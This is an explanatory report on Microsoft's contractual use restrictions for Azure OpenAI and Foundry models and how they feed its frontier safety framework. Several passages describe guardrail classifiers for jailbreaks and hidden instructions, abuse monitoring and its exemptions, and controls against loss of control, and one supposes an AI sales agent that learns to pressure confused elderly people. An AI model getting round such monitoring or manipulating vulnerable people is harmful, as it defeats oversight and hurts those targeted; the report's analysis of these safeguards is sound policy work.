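# Microsoft's Product Terms for Generative AI Services and the Use Restrictions on Azure OpenAI

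## What are these terms, whom do they bind, and why does a safety framework cite them?

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, sells access to generative AI models, which produce text, images, speech or code in response to a customer's input. The buyers are companies, public bodies and software developers. Their software usually sends a prompt to Microsoft's servers and gets an answer back, so they do not receive the model itself. The best-known of these services is Azure OpenAI, which offers models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Azure OpenAI is now part of Microsoft Foundry, a platform where developers choose among models from many companies and build applications on them. Some of these applications are agents, programs in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions.

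Every such customer accepts the Product Terms, the standard terms that Microsoft publishes for its commercial products. Much of the text covers license counts, payment and refunds, for products such as Windows Server as well as AI. The terms also restrict what a customer may do with an AI model and give Microsoft the right to check for misuse and cut off access. Microsoft lists monitoring under the Product Terms as a safety measure in its Frontier Governance Framework, its published policy for assessing and mitigating severe risks from its most capable models. A sales contract therefore serves partly as a safety policy, and how well it can do so depends first on which texts bind which customers.

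### The layers of the contract

The Product Terms bind customers through their licensing agreement with Microsoft. One common form is the Microsoft Customer Agreement, which, according to a copy on a UK government website, consists of general terms, a data protection addendum, the Product Terms and service level agreements. A customer who breaks the Product Terms is therefore in breach of contract.

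The next terms are the Universal License Terms for Online Services, which apply to all the services Microsoft runs for customers over the internet, AI or not. Microsoft publishes them on the web as *For Online Services*. They contain the Acceptable Use Policy, whose twelve entries forbid such things as illegal use, spam and breaking into other people's systems. Only two of the entries mention AI. The policy applies to the customer and anyone who reaches the service through the customer.

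The responsible-use passage of the same terms requires customers of Microsoft AI Services to follow both the Acceptable Use Policy and the Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. Another section covers Microsoft Generative AI Services, the services that generate content. In it, Microsoft says it does not own Output Content (what the service produces in response to a customer's input) and promises not to train foundation models on customers' data without their documented instructions. Customers may not use the output to train models that do much the same job as Microsoft's, except for some fine-tuning that the Azure terms allow.

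The Code of Conduct is a web document outside the Product Terms, but it binds customers because the Product Terms link to it and require them to comply. Microsoft addresses version 2.0, of April 2025, to "all customers of Microsoft AI Services", a wider group than the users of generative AI. It covers Azure OpenAI by name, and also face recognition and synthetic speech, which used to have their own codes. The Code is much longer than the Acceptable Use Policy and more specific to AI. It sets duties for people who build applications and lists forbidden uses and content. It is unrelated to Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026, which concerns how Microsoft's own models behave.

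In the Azure chapter of the Product Terms, Microsoft sorts the models in Foundry by who sells them. Those it sells itself, under its own terms, are called Foundry Models sold by Azure (Azure Direct Models until June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes*). Another company may well have trained them. For these models, Microsoft reserves the right to store prompts and outputs temporarily and to let authorized employees review what its automated systems flag. Microsoft calls this abuse monitoring. Customers it approves for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from those storage and review terms.

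Microsoft labels some services and models Limited Access Services, which means that a customer must register and Microsoft must approve the use. These include custom synthetic voices, face recognition, and changes to the standard filters and monitoring. Microsoft opens models without this label to all Azure customers without a registration form and permits every use that complies with the Product Terms and the Code. For most models, then, Microsoft does not review the intended use in advance under these rules, and the written restrictions have to govern use after the customer already has access.

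Under the Azure chapter, a customer may build an application on Azure and let outsiders use it, but must then ensure that those outsiders comply with the terms. For example, someone chatting with a shop's support bot may never have seen Microsoft's terms, but if they break them, Microsoft's remedy is against the shop.

Some models sold by Azure come with extra conditions from their makers. As of June 2026, Microsoft listed such conditions for models from xAI, Meta, Black Forest Labs and Mistral. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs Meta's express permission to use the Llama models. Black Forest Labs requires customers to run reasonable abuse monitoring on their own end users. Customers using xAI's Grok models must also follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and xAI may enforce that policy as a "third-party beneficiary", someone who can enforce a contract without being a party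 to it.

### One agent on two models

Suppose a retailer uses Foundry to build an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds. The retailer starts with an OpenAI model sold by Azure and later switches to another company's model from the Foundry catalog. Microsoft does not sell this second model as its own and classes it as a Non-Microsoft Product. The table shows which texts bind the retailer before and after the switch. The entries marked "reading" are interpretations that combine clauses, and Microsoft does not state them explicitly.

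| Text | OpenAI model sold by Azure | Third party's model (Non-Microsoft Product) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing agreement | Applies | Applies to the use of Azure and Foundry |
| Acceptable Use Policy | Applies | Applies to the use of Foundry, and to the model by way of the Code (reading) |
| Generative AI Services section | Applies | Does not cover the model (reading) |
| Code of Conduct | Applies | Applies, by an express clause |
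| Storage and review for abuse monitoring | Applies, unless Microsoft has approved an exemption | The Azure clause does not cover the model (reading) |
| Model maker's own terms | None listed for OpenAI (June 2026) | The publisher's license, with any usage policy in it |

Microsoft places models sold by Azure under the Universal License Terms, the Azure terms and any model-specific conditions it lists, and the list of June 2026 had no entry for OpenAI. The reasonable reading is that the retailer owes its duties to Microsoft alone and that OpenAI's own usage policies do not bind it through this contract. Microsoft sells Grok in the same way, but xAI's policy does apply to Grok because the model-specific terms expressly include it. A customer therefore has to check the terms for the particular model.

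After the switch, the license, service and privacy terms between the retailer and the model's publisher govern the use, and Microsoft accepts no responsibility or liability for Non-Microsoft Products. If the license includes the publisher's usage policy, that policy binds the retailer. Since June 2026, the Azure terms have also expressly deemed such models to be Microsoft AI Services "for purposes of the Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct", which prevents customers from avoiding Microsoft's rules by picking a different model from the same catalog. The retailer's agent is therefore subject to both the publisher's terms and Microsoft's code.

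That clause, though, brings in only the Code. The Acceptable Use Policy probably applies to the model anyway, because it governs the use of Foundry, as it does other online services, and the Code forbids uses that conflict with the Product Terms. The monitoring provisions are harder to apply. Microsoft's right to store prompts and have employees review them covers models sold by Azure. A broader clause in the Universal License Terms allows automated classifiers on Microsoft AI Services, but it is debatable whether that clause covers a model that counts as such a service only for the Code's purposes. On this reading, the conduct rules cover more of the catalog than Microsoft's clearest right to monitor compliance does.

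The extension is also specific to Foundry. Microsoft offers third-party models in Azure Databricks, a data analysis service, and classes them as Non-Microsoft Products there too, but the Databricks clause doesn't mention the Code. The Code could therefore apply to a model offered through Foundry but, at least on the face of the text, not to the same model offered through Databricks.

### When a new version binds

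Microsoft changes the Product Terms often. The *Summary of Changes* has 23 dated entries between November 2025 and mid-November 2026, and four of the 2026 entries concern the passage on responsible use of AI. The wording that applies to a customer depends on how that customer pays.

When a customer buys or renews a subscription, Microsoft generally applies the terms current on that day and does not change them during the subscription. However, it may set new terms for new features at any time.

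For much of Azure, the protection is short. A pay-as-you-go customer's subscription term lasts one billing period, and Microsoft renews it automatically. Together, the two clauses appear to mean that new terms apply to such a customer from the next billing period. The older Microsoft Cloud Agreement supports this reading, because under it Microsoft applied the terms current at the start of each billing period to consumption-based services. A customer who commits to an Azure prepayment has a term as long as the commitment.

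On 15 November 2026, Microsoft reworded the responsible-use passage to clarify how it treats Output Content and third-party examples. The new text applies to a pay-as-you-go firm whose billing period began on 1 December, but a firm that made a one-year prepayment commitment in October keeps the old text until the following autumn, unless it starts using something that counts as a new feature. It is not obvious from the clause whether a newly released model counts as a "new feature". If it does, the freeze on terms is less useful to AI customers than to most others, because they tend to change models often.

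Microsoft holds customers to "the most current Code of Conduct, which may be updated from time to time". The firm with the October commitment therefore has a fixed Acceptable Use Policy but a Code that can change, though the same sentence of the Product Terms binds it to both. Its lawyers could argue that the freeze covers everything the Product Terms incorporate, including the Code. Microsoft could point to the Code's own wording, which customers also accept. Microsoft's argument looks stronger, but the clauses do not directly address the conflict. The model-specific terms raise a similar doubt, because since June 2026 they too have been on a separate web page, with no statement about which version applies.

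A Code that Microsoft can change mid-contract has a clear advantage for preventing misuse. If people find a harmful new use for a model, Microsoft can forbid it for all customers at once instead of waiting for their contracts to renew. However, this gives customers less certainty, since a product the contract permits in March may be prohibited in April.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework takes from the terms

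The framework comes from a different part of Microsoft's business. It grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), tracks three capabilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping them carry out destructive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously. The February 2026 version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation.

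The procedure is much the same in both. Microsoft runs general benchmarks on a model as an early warning. If the results show frontier capabilities, it tests the model more deeply for the tracked capabilities and rates the risk of each as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft must reduce any high or critical risk to medium or low before release, and has committed to pausing development and deployment if it cannot.

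Both the 2025 and 2026 versions of Microsoft's safety framework list "abuse monitoring in line with Microsoft's Product Terms" as a way to reduce risk, alongside training the model to refuse harmful requests, documenting its limits and releasing it in phases. The 2025 version also included a sentence on automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The 2026 version omits that sentence and has more on investigating serious incidents and reporting them to regulators.

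Microsoft does not explain why its safety framework cites the Product Terms. The likely reason is that prompts and outputs are the customer's data, so Microsoft needs the customer's agreement to store them and have staff read them, and the Product Terms provide that agreement. The terms also limit what Microsoft can do, since in both versions of the framework it commits to measures that comply with "existing law and contractual agreements". On this reading, the framework gives Microsoft no power over customers beyond what the contract already grants, and a customer with an approved exemption from storage and review keeps it even when the model is dangerous.

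The 2026 version has a second link to the terms, in its appendix on risk levels. The appendix defines low, medium, high and critical risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but not for harmful manipulation. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to evaluate models for that risk. The only concrete measure in the appendix for manipulation so far is a ban on customers using Microsoft's generative AI services to intentionally misinform or manipulate people, with a link to the Code of Conduct.

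The framework and the terms differ in scope. In 2025 Microsoft applied the early-warning tests to models that its teams were optimizing for frontier capabilities or that it otherwise expected to have them. It also applied them to any model whose pre-training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the usual measure of training computation. Under the 2026 version, the tests instead apply to models that fall under the frontier rules of statutes such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. They also apply when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes its own or another company's model, using more than a third of the computation that went into the base model. If Microsoft does not know how much computation went into another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

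The contract has no such thresholds, so it applies even to a retailer's refund bot or a speech service that could not plausibly help anyone build a weapon. It also applies to the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells, whereas the framework, in Microsoft's words, "governs first party frontier model development". An OpenAI model that Microsoft resells without heavy fine-tuning seems to fall outside the framework's tests, although Microsoft's broader AI governance program still covers it. Both the contract and the framework apply to a fairly small set of models, the frontier models that Microsoft has built or substantially retrained and sells under the Product Terms.

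## What may customers not do?

Most of the detailed rules are in the Code of Conduct. The latest version listed in its document history is 2.0, from July 2025. Microsoft designed the Code partly to align with new AI laws such as the EU AI Act, and several of its bans resemble those in the Act. The Acceptable Use Policy, which Microsoft last revised in June 2026, adds rules that mostly protect the services themselves.

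### Duties for people who build applications

The Code sets eight duties for every application that a customer builds on Microsoft's AI services. The retailer whose agent issues refunds, for example, must put strong technical controls on the agent's inputs and outputs so that people are less likely to misuse it for other purposes, such as writing phishing emails. It must also tell shoppers that they are dealing with AI, test the agent continuously, keep it under human oversight and give people a way to report abuse. The remaining duties concern fraudulent accounts, access security, privacy notices and consents, and any further safeguards the particular use requires.

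Microsoft sets no numerical thresholds for testing or oversight, so customers have to judge for themselves how much is enough. That makes sense for a rule that covers both hospitals and shoe shops, but it makes all but the most flagrant breaches hard to prove.

Extra duties apply to systems that can make decisions and act with little or no human intervention. These include the refund agent if it pays refunds without staff approval. In that case, the retailer must have controls that let people monitor the agent's actions, detect anomalies and step in when appropriate, especially where an action is sensitive or irreversible. The retailer must also have ways to warn of failures and fix them, and must document what the agent can do and how it reaches decisions. The Code does not require a person to approve every action, so the retailer could let the agent pay small refunds on its own and hold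 large ones for staff to approve.

The duties for synthetic voices are much more specific. If an application lets members of the public create a voice model, each person may copy only their own voice. The application must generate a new script for every recording, so that nobody can submit an old recording of someone else. Users must also be able to withdraw their voice at any time.

### Forbidden uses

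The Code has 21 usage restrictions. A few are very general, but most concern what AI systems do to individuals. A customer may not let AI make decisions "without appropriate human oversight" if those decisions could seriously affect someone's legal or financial position, job, life opportunities or human rights. A bank can therefore use a model to help assess loan applications, but it can't let the model reject applicants without that oversight.

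Microsoft prohibits some practices even with oversight. Customers may not engage in social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, or predict whether someone will commit crimes based solely on their profile or personality. They may not build face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, or infer emotions from people's faces, movements or speech patterns. The EU AI Act bans emotion inference only in workplaces and schools, whereas the Code has no such limit. The retailer could not have a phone agent detect anger from a caller's tone of voice, though the ban does not seem to cover inferring from the words of an email that a customer is unhappy.

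The Code also forbids ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without their valid consent, with no exception for governments. However, courts and law enforcement may lawfully use the services to infer sensitive information about people if they are under judicial oversight in a country with a fair and independent judiciary.

In the Code, Microsoft bars face recognition for state and local police departments in the United States. In the Azure chapter of the Product Terms, it extends the ban to any US police department. Police anywhere in the world may not run real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Neither ban covers a police force outside the US that wants to compare a stored photograph with a database, but the force would still need Microsoft's approval, as other customers do for identifying people by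 their faces.

The Code forbids customers from impersonating anyone without valid consent. They may not impersonate politicians or government officials even with consent, so a candidate's own campaign may not use Azure to simulate the candidate's voice. The Code also bans erotic or romantic chatbots and forbids customers from removing the digital marks that identify content as AI-generated.

### Forbidden content

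The content rules apply to both what customers put into a model and what comes out. Microsoft forbids content that sexualizes children, even where the law allows it, and all other sexually explicit content. It also forbids graphic violence, hate speech, encouraging suicide, supporting terrorism, and intentionally deceiving people about health or elections. Customers must have the rights to any material they publish using the services.

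Some of these rules are very broad if read literally. One prohibits "content describing or used for purposes of human trafficking", which would cover a charity that uses a model to summarize survivors' statements. The charity could reasonably argue that the rule doesn't apply to it, because the section opens with a ban on handling content "in ways that can inflict harm" and the specific rules make more sense as examples of that. This reading would limit the rules to uses that can inflict harm, but Microsoft does not state that it reads them this way.

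### Protecting the models and the service

The Acceptable Use Policy forbids attempts to gain unauthorized access to a service or disrupt it, "including by intentionally evading or disrupting restrictions in Metaprompts". Metaprompts are standing instructions that steer a model before the user types anything. Jailbreaking a model (deliberately writing prompts to get around its restrictions) can therefore breach the policy. Getting past a restriction by accident does not break this rule.

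Microsoft also bans customers from extracting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without Microsoft's filters or monitoring. A contract is unlikely to deter a determined thief. Under its safety framework, Microsoft relies on encryption and restricted access to protect the weights of high-risk models.

Other entries prohibit scraping data from a service and getting around limits on its programming interfaces. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, notes that the scraping ban has no exception for customers who extract their own data. It concludes that routine exports through documented interfaces are still fine, but that using backup or migration tools that work in unsupported ways now risks a suspension.

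The ban on training similar models on outputs applies only when a customer generates the outputs "for the express purpose" of creating training data. It restricts distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. Microsoft lets customers feed outputs into other AI systems while those systems are running.

The exceptions in the Azure chapter are for fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Unless a model's own terms forbid it, Microsoft lets customers use synthetic data from models sold by Azure to fine-tune:

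- another model sold by Azure, if they tune and deploy it in Foundry;
- a custom model in an Azure AI service, if they tune and use it in that service;
- a tunable model from the Foundry catalog, if they use Azure's tuning tools and run it through Azure's serverless interface;
- a model that modifies inputs or outputs for their own purposes, in an application that interacts with a Microsoft generative AI service.

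The retailer could train a small model to strip card numbers from complaints before they reach the main model, and the clause does not specify where that small model must run. In the other cases, the tuned model stays on Azure, which helps Microsoft's sales and lets Microsoft cut off access to the model.

Some products have stricter limits. Customers may not use Foundry Tools, which include speech and translation services, to improve a competing product, even indirectly. The additional terms Microsoft sets out for Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, appear to rule out using those models' outputs to train any other AI model.

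The policy also restricts uses in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause severe physical or environmental damage. A hospital or factory may still go ahead if it designs its system so that safety stays at a "reasonable, appropriate, and legal" level when the service fails. It does so at its own risk and must cover Microsoft's costs from any resulting claims, without a cap, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. This clause concerns accidents caused by service failures, so it does not apply when a model gives someone correct instructions for making a poison. Other rules have to cover that case.

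### The exception for safety work

People who test AI systems for safety often need to produce the content that the Code forbids. Microsoft therefore allows customers to create or collect such content in order to:

- evaluate, train and improve safety systems and applications for their own use, as far as the Product Terms permit;
- test Microsoft's generative AI services, as far as Microsoft's separate rules for penetration testing permit;
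- fine-tune models that stop people from generating forbidden content.

Customers may use the resulting harmful content only for internal evaluation and reporting, and they remain responsible for obeying the law on keeping, destroying and reporting it. A university that prompts a model to write hate speech can analyze the results, but publishing them as a dataset seems to go beyond the exception.

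The exception also lifts only the Code's restrictions on content. The Acceptable Use Policy still applies, so a tester who wants to jailbreak a Microsoft service has to rely on the penetration-testing rules. The exception doesn't clearly cover actions beyond generating content, such as an agent breaking into a real company's network during a test. For Mistral's models, Microsoft also lists a ban on bypassing their moderation or testing them for vulnerabilities.

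Testers need Microsoft's approval to loosen the filters, and in April 2026 Microsoft extended that requirement to guardrails for high-risk content. According to SAMexpert, only customers with a Microsoft account team were eligible for Limited Access Services as of June 2026. If so, many academics and small firms could test the models only with the standard filters on.

### Comparison with the framework's tracked capabilities

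The table compares the five capabilities that Microsoft tracks in its safety framework with the rules in version 2.0 of the Code and the June 2026 Acceptable Use Policy.

| Tracked capability | Express rules | General rules that may also apply |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | None | Bans on illegal use, harm and aid to terrorists |
| Offensive cyberoperations | Bans on unauthorized access, malware and support for unlawful attacks | Ban on harm |
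| Advanced autonomy | Oversight duties for autonomous systems, but no ban | Ban on consequential decisions without oversight |
| Loss of control | Duty to have controls for monitoring and intervention | Duty to keep people safe if the service fails |
| Harmful manipulation | Bans on deception, subliminal techniques and exploiting vulnerable people | Ban on harm |

Neither the Code nor the policy names CBRN weapons. Making one is a crime in most circumstances, so the ban on illegal use covers the clearest cases. That ban is less useful for research that is lawful but could contribute to a weapon. A question about how a pathogen spreads might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and the general ban on harm is then the relevant rule. If a company offers a biology assistant to the public, its duty to control inputs and outputs probably matters more, because someone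 planning misuse is likely to be one of its users.

Some model makers explicitly restrict weapons-related uses. For Meta's Llama models, Microsoft lists a ban on nuclear applications and on activities subject to US biological and chemical weapons statutes. Black Forest Labs prohibits transferring its models for purposes that export laws forbid, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Azure customers have an explicit rule on biological weapons for Black Forest Labs' image generator but not for OpenAI's models.

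The cyber rules are more direct. The Code prohibits content that supports "unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns". The framework's description of high cyber risk includes discovering chains of zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. But a customer whose model finds such a flaw and who does not use it is not clearly in breach of the Code. Security teams look for these flaws to fix them, so a broader ban would also stop useful work.

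The terms allow autonomy itself. The framework rates a model as critical if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the human labor cost. A customer that used agents to do this would break no express rule, as long as it oversaw them and respected the limits on training data. The required controls guard best against loss of control if they work from outside the model, as a payment cap or a password that staff can revoke would, but they offer little protection if they depend on the model's cooperation.

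The terms are most explicit about manipulation. The ban on subliminal techniques requires an intent to manipulate, but the ban on exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation also covers systems that have a manipulative effect, if significant harm is reasonably likely. A customer could therefore breach the second ban unintentionally, for example by deploying an AI sales agent that learns to pressure confused elderly people.

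Neither the Code nor the policy has a clause on military use, so an army that plans its supply routes with an OpenAI model breaks no express rule. Using a model to choose targets is a harder case, because the ban on harming individuals, read literally, would cover it, and the ban on tracking people without consent might too. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit military and warfare uses and espionage, and a similar clause would be much clearer if Microsoft wanted to keep its models out of weapons.

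### Is the ban on harm too vague?

The Code forbids using the services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". This covers harm that is unintended, minor, or only possible. Taken literally, it would forbid using the services to plan layoffs or to write an advertisement that takes sales from a rival. Microsoft presumably doesn't mean that, but customers have to guess which uses it does mean to forbid. SAMexpert similarly calls the scraping ban "broad enough to raise questions" about automated data extraction in general.

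The case for a broad clause is that nobody can list every misuse in advance. Microsoft comes close to this argument in its framework, where it observes that risks from persuasion often depend on how a customer deploys a model, and then cites the ban on harm. Microsoft can add specific rules to the Code later, but they would come too late for the first person to try a new misuse. The general ban already covers that person, and it also makes gaps in the specific rules harder for customers to exploit.

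This is a good reason to have a broad clause as a backup, but a weaker one for relying on it to cover CBRN weapons, a danger Microsoft has already identified and ranked by severity in its framework. A specific rule can be short, as in Meta's terms. It could also help legitimate users by making clear that vaccine research, for example, is allowed.

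## How does Microsoft detect misuse, and what can it do about it?

Microsoft uses two systems to check how customers use the models it sells through Foundry. Guardrails, formerly called content filters, examine each prompt and answer and can block it immediately. Abuse monitoring looks for recurring misuse and can lead Microsoft to suspend the customer.

### From a prompt to a suspension

Suppose someone tries to make the retailer's refund agent write threats against a shop assistant. The guardrail runs the prompt through classifiers, which are models that recognize particular kinds of content. Microsoft has classifiers that detect hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence and rate its severity. Others detect jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in documents, and protected text or code. If the threat reaches the severity threshold the retailer set, the guardrail blocks it.

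Any customer can change these thresholds, but only approved customers can turn the checks off. Microsoft's instructions confusingly describe the setting that flags content "at low severity and above" as the least restrictive, although it must block the most.

A guardrail that the retailer assigns to its agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. Checks on what the agent sends to its tools and what the tools return are still in preview, and the retailer has to configure them. If the retailer sets up a guardrail only for the conversation with the shopper, nothing scans the agent's instructions to the payment system. The guardrails also don't cover audio models such as Whisper, or agents that customers build outside Microsoft's own agent service.

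Abuse monitoring looks for patterns in the classifiers' results. Microsoft says it scores how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behavior seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score, so a single threat would probably matter much less than fifty jailbreak attempts in one night.

The system may then select a sample of the flagged prompts and outputs for review. By default, another AI model reviews them without storing the text. Microsoft's employees may review them if the automated result is too uncertain or automated review isn't available. They can read only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They use secured workstations to look up individual requests, and a manager must approve their access. For deployments within the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's arrangement for keeping European customers' data in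 Europe, Microsoft promises that these employees will be in the European Economic Area.

If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or terminate access if the customer fails to act, or immediately if the abuse is severe or recurring.

The email goes to the retailer because the Azure resource is in its name, and the retailer will probably need its own logs to find the person responsible. If it can't tell its users apart, it could lose its support agent because of one of them, so it has a practical reason to take seriously the Code's duty to detect fraudulent users.

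Microsoft doesn't make prompts or outputs available to OpenAI or the other companies whose models it sells. This protects customers, but it also leaves evidence of misuse divided between companies. Someone OpenAI has banned from ChatGPT could start again through an application on Azure, and Microsoft might have to detect the misuse on its own. xAI may enforce its own policy against customers who use Grok, but it can't see their prompts.

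### How long does Microsoft keep prompts?

Microsoft says in the Product Terms only that it stores prompts and outputs "temporarily". Its documentation used to give a limit of thirty days. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that the documentation had included this figure in September 2024 but no longer did. A Microsoft employee replied that the limit was still thirty days, but linked only to the general data protection addendum. As of May 2026, the privacy documentation still gave no figure. Thirty days is therefore the best available estimate, though a customer would struggle to enforce a limit on the basis of a forum reply.

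It is also unclear how much Microsoft stores. The old documentation said the service stored all prompts and outputs. The newer version mentions a data store for human review but doesn't say whether unflagged prompts go into it. The storage clause in the Product Terms isn't limited to flagged material, so a cautious customer should assume Microsoft may keep any prompt for a while.

Microsoft is clearer about where it keeps the stored text, which stays in the geography the customer has chosen even if the customer uses a "Global" deployment, in which a data center elsewhere may process the prompt. Preview features can have different rules. For previews of generative AI features, Microsoft separately reserves the right to store data and have employees review what its systems flag.

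### Checking customers in advance

A customer approved for a Limited Access Service may use it only for the purposes given in its registration form. Microsoft can later ask the customer to confirm that the information in the form is still accurate and that it is using the service only as approved. The customer has ten business days to respond. If Microsoft needs further information, the customer must cooperate in providing it within thirty business days.

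If a customer breaks the terms, Microsoft may limit, suspend or terminate its access without notice, as far as is reasonably necessary. This would apply to a company that gets approval to clone an actor's voice for audiobooks and then uses the voice for sales calls. A company that has kept to the terms but no longer meets Microsoft's eligibility criteria gets twelve months' notice, unless security, legal or performance reasons require faster action.

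The notice period also applies when Microsoft restricts a service that used to be open. If Microsoft discovered after release that a model was unusually good at helping people plan cyberattacks, it could make the model a Limited Access Service and turn away new customers at once. Existing customers who didn't qualify could keep using it for a year unless Microsoft invoked the security exception. Microsoft would presumably do so in a serious case, but it doesn't have to.

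Advance checks matter most where later monitoring is difficult. Microsoft offers some Foundry Tools in "disconnected containers", software packages that customers run on their own hardware with no internet connection. Microsoft can't monitor live use of these containers, so it makes them Limited Access. For custom voices, it may keep a copy of each synthetic voice and the speaker's recorded consent, and may compare that recording with the audio used to train the voice, though it doesn't commit to doing so.

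Neither the Product Terms nor the guardrails overview defines the "Guardrails for High-Risk Content" that customers need approval to modify. The overview has no category for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The phrase may refer to separate filters for these, which would explain both the name and the approval requirement, but this is a guess.

Microsoft accepts applications for modified guardrails or abuse monitoring from customers with a Microsoft account team and from members of an eligible program, and all applicants must meet further requirements. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on the same support forum, wrote that the filters kept blocking a prompt Bell considered harmless, even on the most permissive settings. Bell's startup handles sensitive material. According to the post, Microsoft refused the startup's application with the single word "Unmanaged" and said it was not accepting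 applications to become a managed customer.

This makes some sense, because Microsoft knows more about a company it deals with regularly. But whether a customer has an account team depends mostly on its commercial importance, which is a poor guide to how badly it needs an exemption or how safely it would use one.

### Should customers be able to opt out of human review?

Modified abuse monitoring is for customers who have highly sensitive data, don't want Microsoft to store and read their prompts, or have no right to allow it. After Microsoft approves an application, the customer can confirm that storage is off by checking in the Azure portal that "ContentLogging" is set to "false".

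The guardrails stay on unless the customer gets separate approval to change them, and Microsoft may still have AI models review prompts and outputs as they are produced. If the models detect signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of further restrictions.

The case for the exemption is strong. A law firm may have no right to show a client's documents to Microsoft's staff, and a hospital may face similar limits with patient records. Without an exemption, they might have to avoid the service or run their own models, where Microsoft would see nothing. Stored prompts are also at risk of theft.

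Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Accuracy probably drops most in the hardest cases, because employees normally step in when automated review is inconclusive. For example, a biotechnology company's questions about a pathogen may be both highly confidential and hard for a classifier to judge.

Microsoft would also have no stored prompts to search for a customer with the exemption if a new kind of misuse came to light. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a case where the company did have stored logs to search. A flaw in its Copilot assistant had let people open files without leaving a trace in the usual audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in another set of logs and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

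A careful company may deserve an exemption, but the exemption would give the same privacy to anyone who gets into its account, including a rogue employee or someone who stole a password.

The exemption seems reasonable for most models, since it goes to identified customers and leaves the automated checks running. It is harder to justify for a model that Microsoft rates as safe to release partly because of abuse monitoring. Microsoft says "some advanced Models" may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off, but it doesn't name the models or the criteria. Microsoft could compromise by letting vetted staff at the customer review flagged prompts and report serious cases to Microsoft. The prompts would stay confidential, and a human would still look at the doubtful ones.

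### Sanctions and appeals

Four passages let Microsoft restrict a customer who misuses an AI service, and they set different standards.

| Text | Trigger | What Microsoft may do | Limits on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable Use Policy | A violation | Suspend the service | Only as far as reasonably necessary; reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately |
| Responsible-use passage | A "reasonable basis to believe" that the use or output violates the policy or the Code | Limit access to the AI service | None stated |
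| Code of Conduct | Microsoft deems the customer to have violated the Code or the Product Terms | Withdraw access to the service | None; "sole discretion" |
| Limited Access terms | Failure to follow the terms, the registration form or the documentation | Limit, suspend or terminate access | Only as far as reasonably necessary; no notice |

The "reasonable basis" test lets Microsoft act on well-founded suspicion. This is sensible for a safety measure, because someone using a model to write malware could finish while Microsoft was still gathering proof. But a customer could challenge a restriction based only on a classifier's obvious mistake.

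The Code's "sole discretion" is much broader. If Microsoft shut down the retailer's whole agent because of one abusive shopper, the retailer could argue under the Acceptable Use Policy that a warning or a lower usage limit would have been enough. Microsoft could answer that it acted under the Code, which has no such restriction. The texts don't specify which standard applies when a use breaks both, and Microsoft expressly keeps its other remedies.

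None of these passages gives the customer a right of appeal. The closest thing is the opportunity to explain, which Microsoft says in its documentation that it "typically" offers, but there is no independent reviewer or deadline for a reply. A customer who disagrees with the outcome can ask Microsoft to reconsider or bring a claim under the contract. For a firm whose product depends on the model, a mistaken suspension of even a few days could do serious damage before either remedy worked.

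### Losing copyright protection

Microsoft also gives customers a financial reason to leave the safety systems on. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends customers against intellectual property claims over the output of covered products. A customer loses this protection if it "disabled, evaded, disrupted, or interfered with" the content filters or other safety systems while producing the disputed output. In products with configurable safety systems, customers must also implement the mitigations Microsoft publishes.

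To be covered, the customer must also have sufficient rights to its input, and must not use the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe someone's rights. The commitment doesn't cover trademark claims.

The filter condition applies to each disputed output separately. If a publisher turns off the filters for one project and an illustrator sues over an image from another, the publisher is still covered. The clause makes no exception for customers who turned off the filters with Microsoft's approval, so on a literal reading they lose the protection too. It is less clear whether modified abuse monitoring counts as disabling a "safety system". A customer with that exemption may want to get Microsoft's answer in writing.

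This incentive works even if Microsoft doesn't notice at the time that a customer has turned the filters off, because the issue comes up when the customer asks for help with a lawsuit. It should influence companies that publish what they generate, but it will not deter someone who wants help with a weapon and has no interest in copyright.

### Enforcement in practice

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia, alleging that they used credentials stolen from Azure OpenAI customers to generate harmful images and sold access to others. Microsoft had found in July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to make content that violated its rules, and after investigating, it determined that the keys were stolen.

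The terms helped Microsoft recognize the misuse, but the defendants were not parties to the contract, so Microsoft sued them under laws against computer fraud and racketeering, among others. It cut off their access, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities.

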